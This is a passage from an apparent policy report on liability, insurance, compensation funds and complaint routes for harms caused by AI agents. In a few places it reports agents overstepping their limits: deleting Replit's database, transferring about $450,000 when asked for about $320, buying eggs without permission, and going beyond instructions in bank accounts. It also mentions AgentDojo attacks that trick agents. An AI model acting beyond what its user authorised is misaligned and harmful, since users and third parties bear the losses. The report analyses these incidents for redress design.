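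Ramakrishnan's most troubling argument, which also applies to negligence, is that a developer that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence that victims can use against it, including evidence that it knew of the risk and might deserve punitive damages. Strict liability makes this problem worse in some respects, because victims may only need to prove that the model caused the harm. A developer might even prefer to publish its model's weights, since it would have no logs to hand over if the model ran on other people's computers. Under negligence, it would at least risk a jury finding the release careless.

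Weil argues that strict liability encourages research, because a company that must pay for accidents has a reason to look for new safety methods. Under negligence, he argues, a company only has to use established ones. He and Ramakrishnan are partly talking about different stages. A strictly liable developer can save money by finding and fixing a danger before release, but it may lose money by discovering after release that its model has already hurt someone.

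Legislators could counter this by increasing damages for developers that fail to look for harm, disclose it or hire independent auditors. Ramakrishnan suggests all of these increases, as well as personal liability for directors in some cases, but doubts that they would be enough. He wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. The Future of Life Institute also wants safeguards beyond liability. Its proposed *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety tests before companies use or deploy certain AI systems.

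### Middle positions

Capping liability makes the risk easier to insure. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes strict but limited liability for the worst AI accidents, on the model of nuclear power, with the developer as the only company victims can sue. It argues that a cap weakens deterrence less than it seems, because bankruptcy limits what a company pays anyway. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) restates the proposal for a narrow set of catastrophes that do not involve products. Weil rejects the nuclear model because he wants developers or their insurers to bear the cost of the most extreme accidents. A low cap would weaken his approach, but one set above a developer's assets would change little unless the developer also had insurance.

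Others would limit strict liability to particularly dangerous uses or systems. In a statement to the US Senate, Arnold recommends it for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and suggests considering it for the malicious use of stolen or published models. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would apply it to systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous, but would apply ordinary negligence if the developer could guarantee that the system was safe and controllable. Nobody can currently guarantee this for the most capable systems, so the exception would be narrow.

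In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. A hospital or bus company could manage liability at that level, but the caps would do little to compensate the victims of a mass accident. The European Commission did not adopt the plan.

Ramakrishnan would instead keep negligence and make it easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong for a human, a jury could infer that the developer had been careless, without expert testimony. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. The proposal would help the dairy, because its evidence of a break-in could take its claim to a jury. The dairy would still lose if the developer showed it had taken reasonable care.

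Strict liability could also protect only consumers. This option is worth considering because members of IMDA's working group disagreed about strict liability as a general rule. Someone like Alice cannot inspect an assistant or negotiate its terms, whereas a large company can test an agent and bargain over who bears the risk. But the rule would have to depend on more than who bought the system, because the dairy, though a business, had no more chance than Alice to negotiate with the companies behind the agent.

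## Insurance and compensation funds

A court judgment is worth little if the defendant cannot pay. Insurers collect premiums from many customers and pay for the losses of a few. Compensation funds collect contributions from an industry or from taxpayers and pay people who meet set criteria. Either can pay more than the company at fault owns, and sometimes much sooner than a lawsuit would.

### How insurers pay victims and set prices

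Two kinds of policy could pay for the dairy's spoiled milk. The dairy's own property insurance may cover lost stock whoever was at fault, and its insurer can then try to recover the money from the café chain. The chain's liability insurance pays what the chain legally owes to others, so the dairy still has to show that the chain is liable, or make a strong enough case for a settlement. Liability insurers usually pay for the defence too, which could make the dairy's claim harder to win, although the insurance could also make it easier for the dairy to collect any money it is owed.

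An insurer bases its price on the expected loss. If an ordering agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a €50,000 loss, the expected annual loss is €500. The insurer adds its expenses, a profit and the cost of holding reserves for bad years. If a new approval step would halve the risk, the insurer can take €250 off the price, which gives the customer a reason to add the step. Most policies also require the customer to pay the first part of each loss, called the deductible, which gives customers a reason to stay careful.

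Insurers can estimate the risk of car crashes from decades of claims, but they have few claims involving AI agents. Last year's claims may also be of little use once developers have replaced the models involved. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, assessed generative AI against the standard criteria for an insurable risk. The worst problems it found were the size of the largest possible losses, the size of the average loss and how much more customers know about their own risk than insurers do.

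A survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers for the association suggests that the gap in knowledge matters. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the buyers most interested in AI cover were heavy users of generative AI and companies that had already had serious incidents. Insurers call this adverse selection. If they charge everyone an average price, careful companies find it too expensive and leave, and the price has to rise for the rest.

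### One model failing for many customers

AI can turn a single mistake into thousands of claims. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted vision system that approves an entire run of defective products before anyone notices.

Suppose an insurer covers many cafés, each with that 1% chance of a €50,000 loss. In one version, the agents fail independently. In the other, half the risk comes from a model that all the cafés share, and in one year out of 200 a bad update to it makes every agent fail at once. The expected loss is €500 per café in both versions. The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss per café in a given year, which measures how far that average typically is from €500.

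| Cafés insured | Separate failures | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €497 | €3,527 |
| 10,000 | €50 | €3,509 |
| 1,000,000 | €5 | €3,509 |

With separate failures, adding customers makes the total predictable, which is what makes insurance work. With a shared model, adding customers barely helps. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, give the variance that remains however many customers there are:

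q(1 − q) × (S − I)²

Here q is the chance of a common failure in a given year, S is the average loss per customer in a year with a common failure, and I is the average loss per customer in other years. In the example, q(1 − q)(S − I)² is 0.005 × 0.995 × (€50,000 − €251)², and its square root is about €3,509.

If an insurer covered 1,000 cafés whose AI agents ran on the same model, and charged each €500 a year for expected losses, it would collect €500,000 a year. If a bad update to the model then caused each café to lose €50,000, the insurer would owe €50 million. It could buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, or limit its total payment for any one model's failure. A limit of €10 million would keep the insurer solvent, but each café would receive only €10,000 for its €50,000 loss. The insurer could also look for customers who use different models, although most prominent agents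 run on models from three families.

### The American exclusions of January 2026

Many older business policies do not mention AI, so they may cover AI losses that insurers never priced. Insurers call this "silent AI". AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents, reported finding such cover mainly in policies for cyber incidents, company directors, technology errors and general liability, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

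In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Most American general liability insurers base their policies on ISO's standard forms. Insurance Journal (2026) published descriptions of the exclusions from Verisk, ISO's parent company.

| Form | Policy it changes | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
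| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only, such as defamation |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Verisk's general liability exclusions for generative AI define it as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including code. According to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the Big "I", an association of independent insurance agents, Verisk based this definition on government sources and work by state insurance regulators. An agent built on a language model clearly fits the definition. A self-driving car is harder to classify because a court would have to decide whether a steering command is a "response".

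If the café chain were American and its policy included the CG 40 47 exclusion, its insurer could refuse to pay for the dairy's milk. The chain would still owe the dairy whatever a court awarded, but would have to pay it from its own funds. The exclusion would make less difference to the caterer who lost €12,000 of bookings, because general liability policies usually don't cover purely financial losses anyway.

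The scope of the AI exclusions depends largely on how courts read the words "arising out of". Suppose an AI system writes a café's staff schedule and leaves one barista alone at the busiest hour, and she spills boiling water on a customer. The insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, while the café could argue that it arose out of the handling of boiling water. American courts often read the phrase broadly, but they also tend to interpret exclusions against the insurer that wrote them. Insurance Journal reported in July that no leading case had yet tested the AI exclusions.

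Nobody seems to know how many customers have lost cover. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had filed the ISO forms or their own equivalents by April, and that 2,369 exclusion records were in force across 49 states by mid-year. Those records are forms that insurers may use, so they are weaker evidence than the headline suggests. Big "I" explains in *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* that insurers often file a form to keep the option open and then apply it only to some customers. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

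State regulators have mostly not objected to AI exclusions. In filings from January to April, they approved over 41% and refused less than 1%, while more than half had no reported decision. When they refused, they gave reasons such as overly broad wording and missing definitions. Some insurers have gone further than ISO. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, written for policies covering directors, professional errors and trustees, extends even to a customer's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

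Lam defends exclusions by arguing that underwriters "might just walk away from the risk" without them. This is a fair point about customers whose businesses are otherwise easy to insure, but exclusions do not help the people harmed by those customers' AI agents.

### Policies that do cover AI

Some insurers now cover AI risks that other policies exclude. CFC, a specialist insurer, is adding explicit AI wording to its policies for technology errors, professional liability and cyber incidents. Munich Re and Armilla also offer AI cover. Testudo, which sells policies on behalf of insurers at the Lloyd's market in London, designed a policy to fill the gap left by the ISO exclusions. According to Big "I", the policy covers injury, property damage, defamation, copyright claims, leaked data and other people's financial losses from AI errors. Testudo planned to sell it only to companies that use AI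 from a vendor, and not yet to developers, vendors, or companies that customise a model to build their own application.

In August, however, Rosanes (2026) wrote in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that the excluded cover had no "admitted" replacement. An admitted policy comes from a state-licensed insurer on terms filed with the regulator. Other policies may be sound, but state guarantee funds generally don't pay claims on them if the insurer fails.

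AIUC combines insurance with a safety standard called AIUC-1. According to Fortune (2025), independent auditors try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and the price of the insurance then reflects the agent's safety. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, has obtained the certificate and says that businesses can now insure against an agent giving a customer wrong information. This gives providers a financial reason to fix what an audit finds. But a company that sells certificates also has a reason to make them easy to obtain, unless it or its insurers lose money when a certified agent fails. AIUC's standard will be easier to judge when insurance claims involving certified and uncertified agents can be compared.

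Exclusions may also become more selective. Analysts at Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurers' filings, told Big "I" that they expect some insurers to exclude all AI and others to cover uses that the customer discloses and an auditor can check. Under the second approach, a business such as a café chain would benefit from keeping good logs before anything goes wrong.

### Britain's insurer-pays-first rule

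When a human driver injures someone in Britain, the victim normally has to show that the driver was careless, and the driver's insurer pays. A self-driving car has no driver to blame, so victims might have to sue its manufacturer. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 avoids this by making the car's insurer pay first.

Suppose an insured self-driving car hits Nadia, a cyclist in Leeds, and her injuries and lost wages come to £60,000. To claim from the car's insurer, she has to show that the car was driving itself and caused the accident, but not that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. If she was 25% to blame because she ignored a red light, the insurer owes her £45,000.

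| Person or property | What the car's insurer owes |
|---|---|
| Cyclists, pedestrians and people in other vehicles | Compensation for death, injury and property damage |
| People inside the self-driving car, including its owner | Compensation for death and injury |
| Someone who wrongly let the car start driving itself | Nothing, if that was the only cause of the accident |
| An owner who knowingly skipped a safety-critical update | Possibly nothing, if the policy says so |
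| The car itself, and goods it carries for payment | Nothing under this rule |

If Nadia could have sued the manufacturer, the insurer can now do so in her place. It normally has two years to sue, and it must prove a defect or carelessness, as she would have had to. If it recovers more than it paid Nadia, she gets the difference. An insurer is much better placed than she is to bring such a case, because it employs experts, sees many similar crashes and can afford to lose. Manufacturers therefore still have a reason to make safe cars.

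The Act does not define what it means for a car to "cause" an accident. If a motorcyclist runs into the back of a self-driving car that has braked correctly for a child, a court would have to decide whether the car caused the motorcyclist's injuries.

This part of the Act has been in force since April 2021, but it applied only to models on a government list, and the list was still empty when Parliament voted in 2024 to replace the list. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government will instead authorise each type of vehicle, and the insurer-pays-first rule will apply to authorised vehicles. The 2024 Act also makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the car is driving itself. It provides for inspectors to investigate incidents and makes it a crime for companies to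 withhold or falsify certain safety information, which may help insurers recover money from manufacturers.

Most of this depends on detailed regulations. The government planned to pilot driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and to introduce the full system in the second half of 2027. A pilot vehicle without the new authorisation seems to fall outside the insurer-pays-first rule, so its victims would have to rely on ordinary motor insurance and prove fault. The rule is well designed, but there is no record of claims to show how well it works.

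### Whether the rule could work for software agents

If the café chain had to insure its purchasing agent on the same terms, its insurer would pay the dairy €8,000 and then decide whether to pursue the system provider or the model developer. The dairy would not need to learn how the model works. This would be much better for the dairy than a negligence claim, but the British rule relies on features of cars that agents lack.

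British motor insurers jointly fund a body that pays the victims of uninsured and untraced drivers. A similar body for AI agents might have to pay for a large share of all incidents, at the expense of the companies that bought insurance. Cars have number plates, registered keepers and compulsory insurance, but anyone can download an agent and run it from a rented server, and its victims may never find out whose it was.

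It is unclear who would buy insurance for an AI assistant when the user chooses its tasks, one company sells it and another trained the model. A law could require the deployer to buy it when the deployer is a business, and the system provider to buy it when the user is a consumer, since victims or users can find those parties most easily. If two agents caused a loss together, their insurers could each pay half and settle the exact shares later, as motor insurers often do.

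AI agents are harder to insure than cars because of the size and type of loss they can cause. A car can injure only the people near it, and a British insurer's liability for property damage is limited to about £1.2 million per accident. An agent can harm thousands of people in an afternoon, mostly by losing their money or exposing their data, and the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 covers neither kind of harm. Extending the Act's insurance rule to every financial loss could make the insurance unaffordable.

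An insurance requirement would suit agents that need someone's permission to act. Banks and payment networks could refuse to let an agent spend money unless its deployer proved it had insurance, and the insurer could pay first for unauthorised purchases, up to a fixed sum. The requirement would not stop an agent that breaks into a system with a stolen password, because nobody would check whether its deployer was insured.

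### Promises backed by a deposit

Hua and colleagues propose a faster way for users to get paid. Under their verifiable agent insurance, a provider makes a promise that a computer can check, such as "this assistant will email only people on this list". It deposits money and records the promise on a blockchain, a shared record that the provider cannot later alter. A claim then works as follows:

1. Software records every tool the agent uses and sends the user a signed code after each entry. The code no longer matches if anyone changes the earlier records.
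2. A user who thinks the agent has broken the promise files a claim and puts down a small bond.
3. The provider has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier.
4. The verifier's program checks the record against the promise. If the agent broke it, or if the record is missing or altered, the user receives a fixed payment and gets the bond back. Otherwise the bond goes to the provider.

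The third and fourth steps ensure that a provider gains nothing by failing to keep logs, which solves a problem that the EU's product liability rules leave open. The researchers tested the checking program on three sets of agent tasks and changed two of them to record more, for instance by logging a user's permission as a separate entry instead of leaving it in the conversation.

| Test | Runs with a broken rule | Detected with the original records | Detected with fuller records |
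|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, in which attackers try to trick agents | 427 | 399 | Not retested |
| τ³-bench, customer service for shops and airlines | 274 | 49 | 164 |
| ClawsBench, office work | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) |

The totals make the system look better than it is, since most of the detections come from AgentDojo, where at least one promise named the exact harmful link that the attackers used. In the customer service test, the program detected only 18% of the runs with a broken rule, though better logging alone raised that to 60%.

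False alarms could be the more serious problem. With fuller records, the program wrongly found a broken promise in 22 of 298 runs, or 7.4%. If agents broke a promise in 1,000 of 100,000 sessions, the program would, at the tested rates, detect about 800 of them but also wrongly flag more than 7,300 of the other 99,000. Most users would have no reason to file a claim in those wrongly flagged sessions, but anyone who learned how the program misreads a record could file one and win.

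Hua and colleagues also applied their design to nine real incidents. The design could have identified the deletion of Replit's database if the provider had marked the database tool as destructive. It could also have detected a transfer by an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which sent a stranger about $450,000 in cryptocurrency when he had asked for about $320. It could not identify what a general computer command had deleted, or determine whether an agent's article about a software maintainer was defamatory.

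Each provider pays claims from its own deposit, so the system doesn't pool risk as insurance does, despite its name. In the paper's example, a provider deposits 1 unit of the cryptocurrency ether and promises 0.1 for each violation. If a bad update affected 1,000 users, the first ten would be paid and the rest would wait for a new deposit that might never come. The payment is the same whether a user lost €5 or €5,000. Only someone registered for the session can claim, so the dairy would get nothing. The design works best as a guarantee between a provider and its customers, though its record-keeping would also be useful to an ordinary insurer.

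### Pricing risk from an agent's records

Xu and colleagues use similar records to decide what an insurer should charge. They argue that an insurer can tell little about the risk from the name of the model, since the same command can be harmless on a test database and ruinous at a bank. Their method scores each action an agent takes, mainly by whether anyone can undo it and how much it could damage. It then combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy to estimate the loss the insurer would have to cover.

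The researchers compared this with charging every customer of the same product the same price. On 25,000 simulated tasks, the average pricing error fell from about $17,700 to $569. The single price overcharged low-risk customers by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and undercharged some financial businesses by up to $55,000. These results are less impressive because the researchers had no insurance claims to work with and used their own rules to generate the losses that the prices were supposed to predict. An expert review accepted 295 of 300 of the resulting labels, which shows that the rules are reasonable but doesn't confirm the dollar amounts. On real records from coding agents, the score ranked a risky run above a safe one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

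Better prices did not reduce the worst losses, because a premium only moves a loss from one party to another. When the researchers used the same scores to decide which actions to review or block, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72% on 1,000 real coding tasks. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but had to review 51% of the tasks, compared with 19% when using the scores. An insurer could therefore require selective reviews as a condition of cover and charge a lower premium. The losses in this test were also estimates.

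Accurate prices did not keep a simulated insurer solvent. Premiums that ignored the risk of very bad years covered claims and costs less than 5% of the time. Adding a large charge for that risk raised this to about 80%, but fewer customers bought the insurance.

Xu and colleagues limit their method to agents with a defined role, fixed permissions and a history of similar tasks. The café chain's purchasing agent could qualify, but Alice's assistant, which might book a class one day and sort her medical bills the next, could not. Neither could an agent that sets its own goals. Insurers may well find it easiest to cover agents with narrow, predictable roles, which are the ones people worry about least.

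### Three no-fault schemes

A no-fault scheme pays people who meet set criteria without deciding who was to blame. The three schemes below differ mainly in how much they leave to the courts.

| | US vaccine injury programme | US nuclear scheme (Price-Anderson Act) | New Zealand's accident scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays in | Vaccine buyers, through a tax of $0.75 for each disease a dose protects against | Reactor operators: $500 million of insurance per site, then up to about $166 million per reactor after an accident | Employers, workers, vehicle owners and taxpayers |
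| Who can claim | People with a lasting or serious injury from a covered vaccine, and families after a death | Anyone harmed by a nuclear accident | Anyone injured by accident in New Zealand, including visitors |
| What they receive | Care costs and lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and $250,000 for a death | Court awards or settlements, up to about $16 billion in total per accident | Treatment, rehabilitation and 80% of lost earnings, up to a weekly maximum |
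| Right to sue | Only after using the programme, and not over the vaccine's design | Kept, but subject to the total limit | Lost for covered injuries, except for damages meant to punish |

Congress set up the vaccine programme in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. Claimants bring their cases against the government in a special court. An official table lists injuries that each vaccine is known to cause and how soon they appear. If someone has a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a listed vaccine, for example, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it. People whose injuries are not in the table must prove the link with medical evidence, which can take years. The programme has paid out more than $5 billion since 1988, and it usually pays claimants' lawyers even when they lose.

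The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is only partly a no-fault scheme. Victims still claim against the reactor's operator, but after the most serious accidents the operator cannot defend itself by arguing that it was careful. If claims exceed $500 million, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, so each has a reason to care about its competitors' safety. Operators have never had to make these contributions. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. If an accident exceeded the Act's limit, Congress would have to decide what to do, so the most severe losses would fall on taxpayers or victims.

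New Zealand's scheme has paid for accidental injuries since 1974 and now accepts about two million claims a year. Mira, the dinner guest whom the household assistant burned, would need only to show that she had an accident to receive treatment and most of her wages, without anyone examining the assistant. But she could not sue its provider for compensation. The scheme would also pay nothing for Jonas's photos, the caterer's bookings or the dairy's milk, because it covers personal injury, not property or financial loss.

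### A no-fault fund for AI agents

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, considers a compensation fund for everyday harm from AI agents, leaving catastrophes aside. Its main argument for a fund is that victims would not have to work out which of several companies was at fault. One of its examples is a journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31.43 on eggs without permission. He could complain to the company, but the loss was too small to sue over.

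A fund would have to know that an agent caused the harm. Haykel omits this requirement and writes that a fund would need only to verify that harm occurred and fits a covered category. The vaccine programme can presume causation for some injuries because doctors have studied millions of doses. A fund could draw up a similar table for a few harms caused by agents. For example, if a payment came from an agent's account and the logs contain no approval, the fund could presume that the agent made an unauthorised purchase. Such a table could not show whether the identities of the strangers in Alice's case were stolen because of her assistant or because of an older leak.

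Haykel identifies the shortage of data as a critical obstacle to funding. Suppose a fund covers unauthorised purchases for 10 million users and expects one user in 1,000 to lose €200 each year. It needs €2 million a year, or 20 cents per user. If the true rate is one in 100, the money will run out in about five weeks. Haykel suggests a federal incident reporting programme to collect the missing data, and pilot schemes in areas such as financial services, where agents perform a narrower range of tasks. A pilot might cover only unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount, which would reduce costs but exclude small losses, such as an unauthorised purchase of eggs.

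Contributions to a compensation fund would probably have to be compulsory. If they were voluntary, developers with the safest agents could leave to avoid paying for their competitors' mistakes, as careful customers leave an insurer that charges everyone the same price. In a compulsory fund, these developers would still subsidise careless companies unless contributions were based on risk, and the data needed to assess that risk is missing.

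Haykel also warns that developers may spend less on safety if a shared fund pays for their mistakes. The vaccine programme is a poor model in this respect. American regulators review vaccines before they can be sold, so manufacturers must meet a safety standard before they are protected from lawsuits. AI agents need no comparable approval, so a fund that took away the right to sue would remove one of the few pressures on their developers without replacing it.

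Two hybrid schemes that Haykel describes avoid most of this. No-fault car insurance in some American states pays for minor injuries but lets people sue over severe ones. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter cannot or will not, then tries to recover the money. The oil fund's approach is more promising for agents, for the same reason that Britain's rule is promising for cars. A similar fund could pay the dairy its €8,000 within weeks, then use its own lawyers and engineers to find out which company should repay it.

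## Complaints, refunds and reversals without a lawsuit

No such fund exists for AI agents yet, so someone who loses a small sum has to sue, complain or give up. Priya, who lives in Bristol, asks an AI assistant to book a hotel in York for her sister's wedding. It books the wrong weekend at a non-refundable £180, and the hotel won't change the dates. Suppose a small claim against the assistant's provider would cost £60 in court fees and eight hours of her time, which she values at £15 an hour. She has a 60% chance of winning, and would then recover the fees but nothing for her time. On average, suing would leave her worse off:

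0.6 × £180 − 0.4 × £60 − 8 × £15 = −£36.

On these figures, a claim is worth bringing only for losses above £240. Hiring a lawyer would raise that threshold, because English courts rarely order the loser of a small claim to pay for the winner's lawyer. If the same fault affected 50,000 customers, they would lose £9 million between them, and the provider might never face a claim.

### What makes a complaint procedure effective

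Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles sets out criteria for complaint procedures outside the courts. The criteria are not binding, but they are a useful checklist for Priya's case.

| Criterion | What it would mean for Priya |
|---|---|
| Legitimate | She can trust the procedure, and somebody answers for running it fairly |
| Accessible | She can find it and use it without high costs or fear of retaliation |
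| Predictable | She knows the stages, roughly how long each takes and what she could get |
| Equitable | She can get the information and advice she needs, such as the assistant's log |
| Transparent | The company tells her how her complaint is progressing and publishes its overall results |
| Rights-compatible | The outcome respects her human rights |
| A source of continuous learning | The company uses complaints like hers to prevent others |
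| Based on engagement and dialogue | The company consults users about the procedure and tries to agree on a solution |

The last criterion applies only to procedures that companies run themselves. According to the commentary to Principle 31, a company cannot legitimately be both the subject of a complaint and its judge, so an independent body should decide if the two sides can't agree. A support chatbot that replies within a second is accessible, but it meets few of the other criteria if it cannot look up the customer's booking or approve a refund.

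Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service is free for consumers, and a bank must comply with its final decision if the customer accepts it. In 2025 it charged firms £650 for most cases after their first three in a year, so a bank had a reason to settle a £180 complaint even if it expected to win. The service covers banks and payment companies, but it would probably not cover a company that sells a general-purpose AI assistant.

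### Human review of automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects on people, such as refusing a loan or rejecting a job applicant. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person reach a human reviewer, give their side and contest the result. It normally has one month to respond, and can take two more if the request is complicated.

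The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision, but doesn't have to change it. If a company's screening system rejects a job applicant, a recruiter can review her application and reject it for the same reason. Article 22 of the GDPR also doesn't apply if a person played a real part in the original decision. Regulators don't treat approving 200 rejections an hour without reading them as real involvement, but the applicant would have trouble proving that a recruiter did this unless the company kept records of the reviews.

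In the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), a German lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, SCHUFA could have denied making any decision, while the lender could have said it didn't know how the score worked. The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells scores of job applicants to employers, even if the employers make the final choice.

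The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held in February 2025 that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides what she may see.

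Under Article 85 of the EU AI Act, anyone with reason to think a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that significantly affects them and that they believe harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this right applies even if a person made the final decision.

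| Right | What it requires | What it does not require |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation must offer human review and a chance to contest the decision | A different result |
| AI Act, Article 85 | The authority must take the complaint into account in its supervision | A ruling on the complainant's own case, or compensation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | A review, a reversal or compensation |

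A rejected job applicant might learn under Article 86 of the AI Act that the system marked her down for a two-year gap in her employment, but the Act gives her no right to have the decision reconsidered. She would need Article 22 of the GDPR or discrimination law for that, and a separate GDPR claim for compensation. The explanation would still help her decide whether to bring one. Article 86 will probably be little use before December 2027, when the postponed rules for high-risk uses such as hiring begin to apply.

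None of this helps Priya, because a wrong hotel booking is neither a legal decision about her nor a high-risk use of AI.

### Whether the customer authorised the payment

If the assistant had bought Priya the wrong coat, she could have sent it back. British and EU law let consumers cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This right doesn't cover hotel rooms for specific dates, and the hotel did nothing wrong, so she has to seek redress from her bank or the assistant's provider.

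British banks must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Priya could argue that the payment was unauthorised because she had agreed to pay for a different weekend. Her bank could reply that she had let the assistant pay hotels, and that it could not have known which weekend she wanted. The bank's argument seems stronger, since it would otherwise have to investigate every conversation between a customer and her software.

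American law raises the same problem more sharply. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, explains that Regulation E limits what consumers lose to unauthorised electronic transfers, generally to $50 for a lost or stolen card if they report it within two business days. But a transfer does not count as unauthorised if the customer had given access to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. The official commentary applies this even when a relative or colleague spends more than the customer allowed.

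| What happened | Likely result under Regulation E |
|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen bank card | Unauthorised, so the customer's loss is limited |
| A customer's brother, to whom she lent her card, spends too much | The customer pays |
| A customer's AI agent pays the wrong person | Untested, but the bank will compare the agent to the brother |
| The agent pays again after the customer has told the bank to block it | Probably unauthorised |
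| A criminal steals the customer's login from the agent | Untested; the customer can argue that she never gave the criminal access |

The comparison with the brother isn't perfect, because Regulation E refers to a "person" and software is not one. A bank could instead call the agent the customer's own tool, or say that she gave access to the company behind it. Under all three arguments, the customer pays for the agent's mistakes. According to Colliander, neither regulators nor courts have decided whether an AI agent counts as an authorised intermediary.

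### Bank terms for AI agents

On 13 October 2026 Jamie Dimon, chief executive of the American bank JPMorgan Chase, said the bank was blocking outside AI agents from customer accounts, as Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*. The bank still supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, which connect accounts to other companies' services. Its competitors soon tightened their own rules.

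| Bank | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Third parties may not log in with a customer's details; a customer who lets an outside AI in bears all losses, even from unintended acts |
| Wells Fargo | The bank treats an agent's instructions as the customer's own; she must withdraw its access, keep proof and show it on request |
| Citi | The customer bears the loss even if the AI tool leaks her login or someone hacks it; the terms don't cover Citi's own agents |
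| Bank of America | The bank limits agents' access while it works out who is liable, and wants a person to approve money leaving an account |

Most of these details come from Colliander. Bank of America's position comes from Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*. Wells Fargo's own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), is milder than the contract, so a customer who read only the summary could easily underestimate her risk. The summary says the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's, whereas the contract, as quoted by Faisal (2026) in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, deems them "initiated and authorized directly by you".

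The idea that customers are responsible for services acting on their behalf is older than AI agents. A sample bank contract collected by Law Insider treats any outside service that downloads a customer's account data as her agent and holds her responsible for its transactions. Those services mostly read data, but an AI agent can also misunderstand a request and move money. EconoTimes' *Axios Reports AI Agents Reached U.S. Bank Accounts, Sometimes Beyond Instructions* (2026) reports that customers had usually given the agents access, but some agents appeared to go further than their users wanted.

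Banks can reasonably require notice when a customer withdraws an agent's access, because they can't see what she told the agent. Wells Fargo told American Banker that customers can also withdraw access outside the bank's systems, so the bank may not know about it. Requiring the customer to keep proof is harder to defend, because the agent's provider may not give her any. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that she told her agent to stop and it carries on anyway. Under Wells Fargo's terms, the customer remains liable until the bank has been told.

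The terms are predictable, but they do poorly on Principle 31's fairness requirement because the customer knows the least about why the agent failed. Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, because an agent could move idle savings to a competitor that pays more interest. Bill Demchak, chief executive of PNC, another American bank, argues that AI developers should bear responsibility for accidents, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). Developers are better placed than customers to prevent mistakes, but a contract between a bank and its customer cannot make a developer compensate the customer.

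Federal law overrides the banks' terms where they conflict, and both JPMorgan's and Wells Fargo's terms say so. A consumer cannot sign away her rights under Regulation E. If she reports an error, the bank generally has ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it puts the disputed money back in her account in the meantime. This is a good complaint route for errors the regulation covers, but it may not cover a misunderstood instruction.

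### Card disputes and records of consent

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have their own refund procedure, called a chargeback, in which the customer's bank takes a payment back from the seller's bank. The usual grounds include fraud, goods that never arrive and goods that don't match their description. Priya's room matches its description, so her claim would probably fail. Making the hotel pay for her assistant's mistake would also be unfair.

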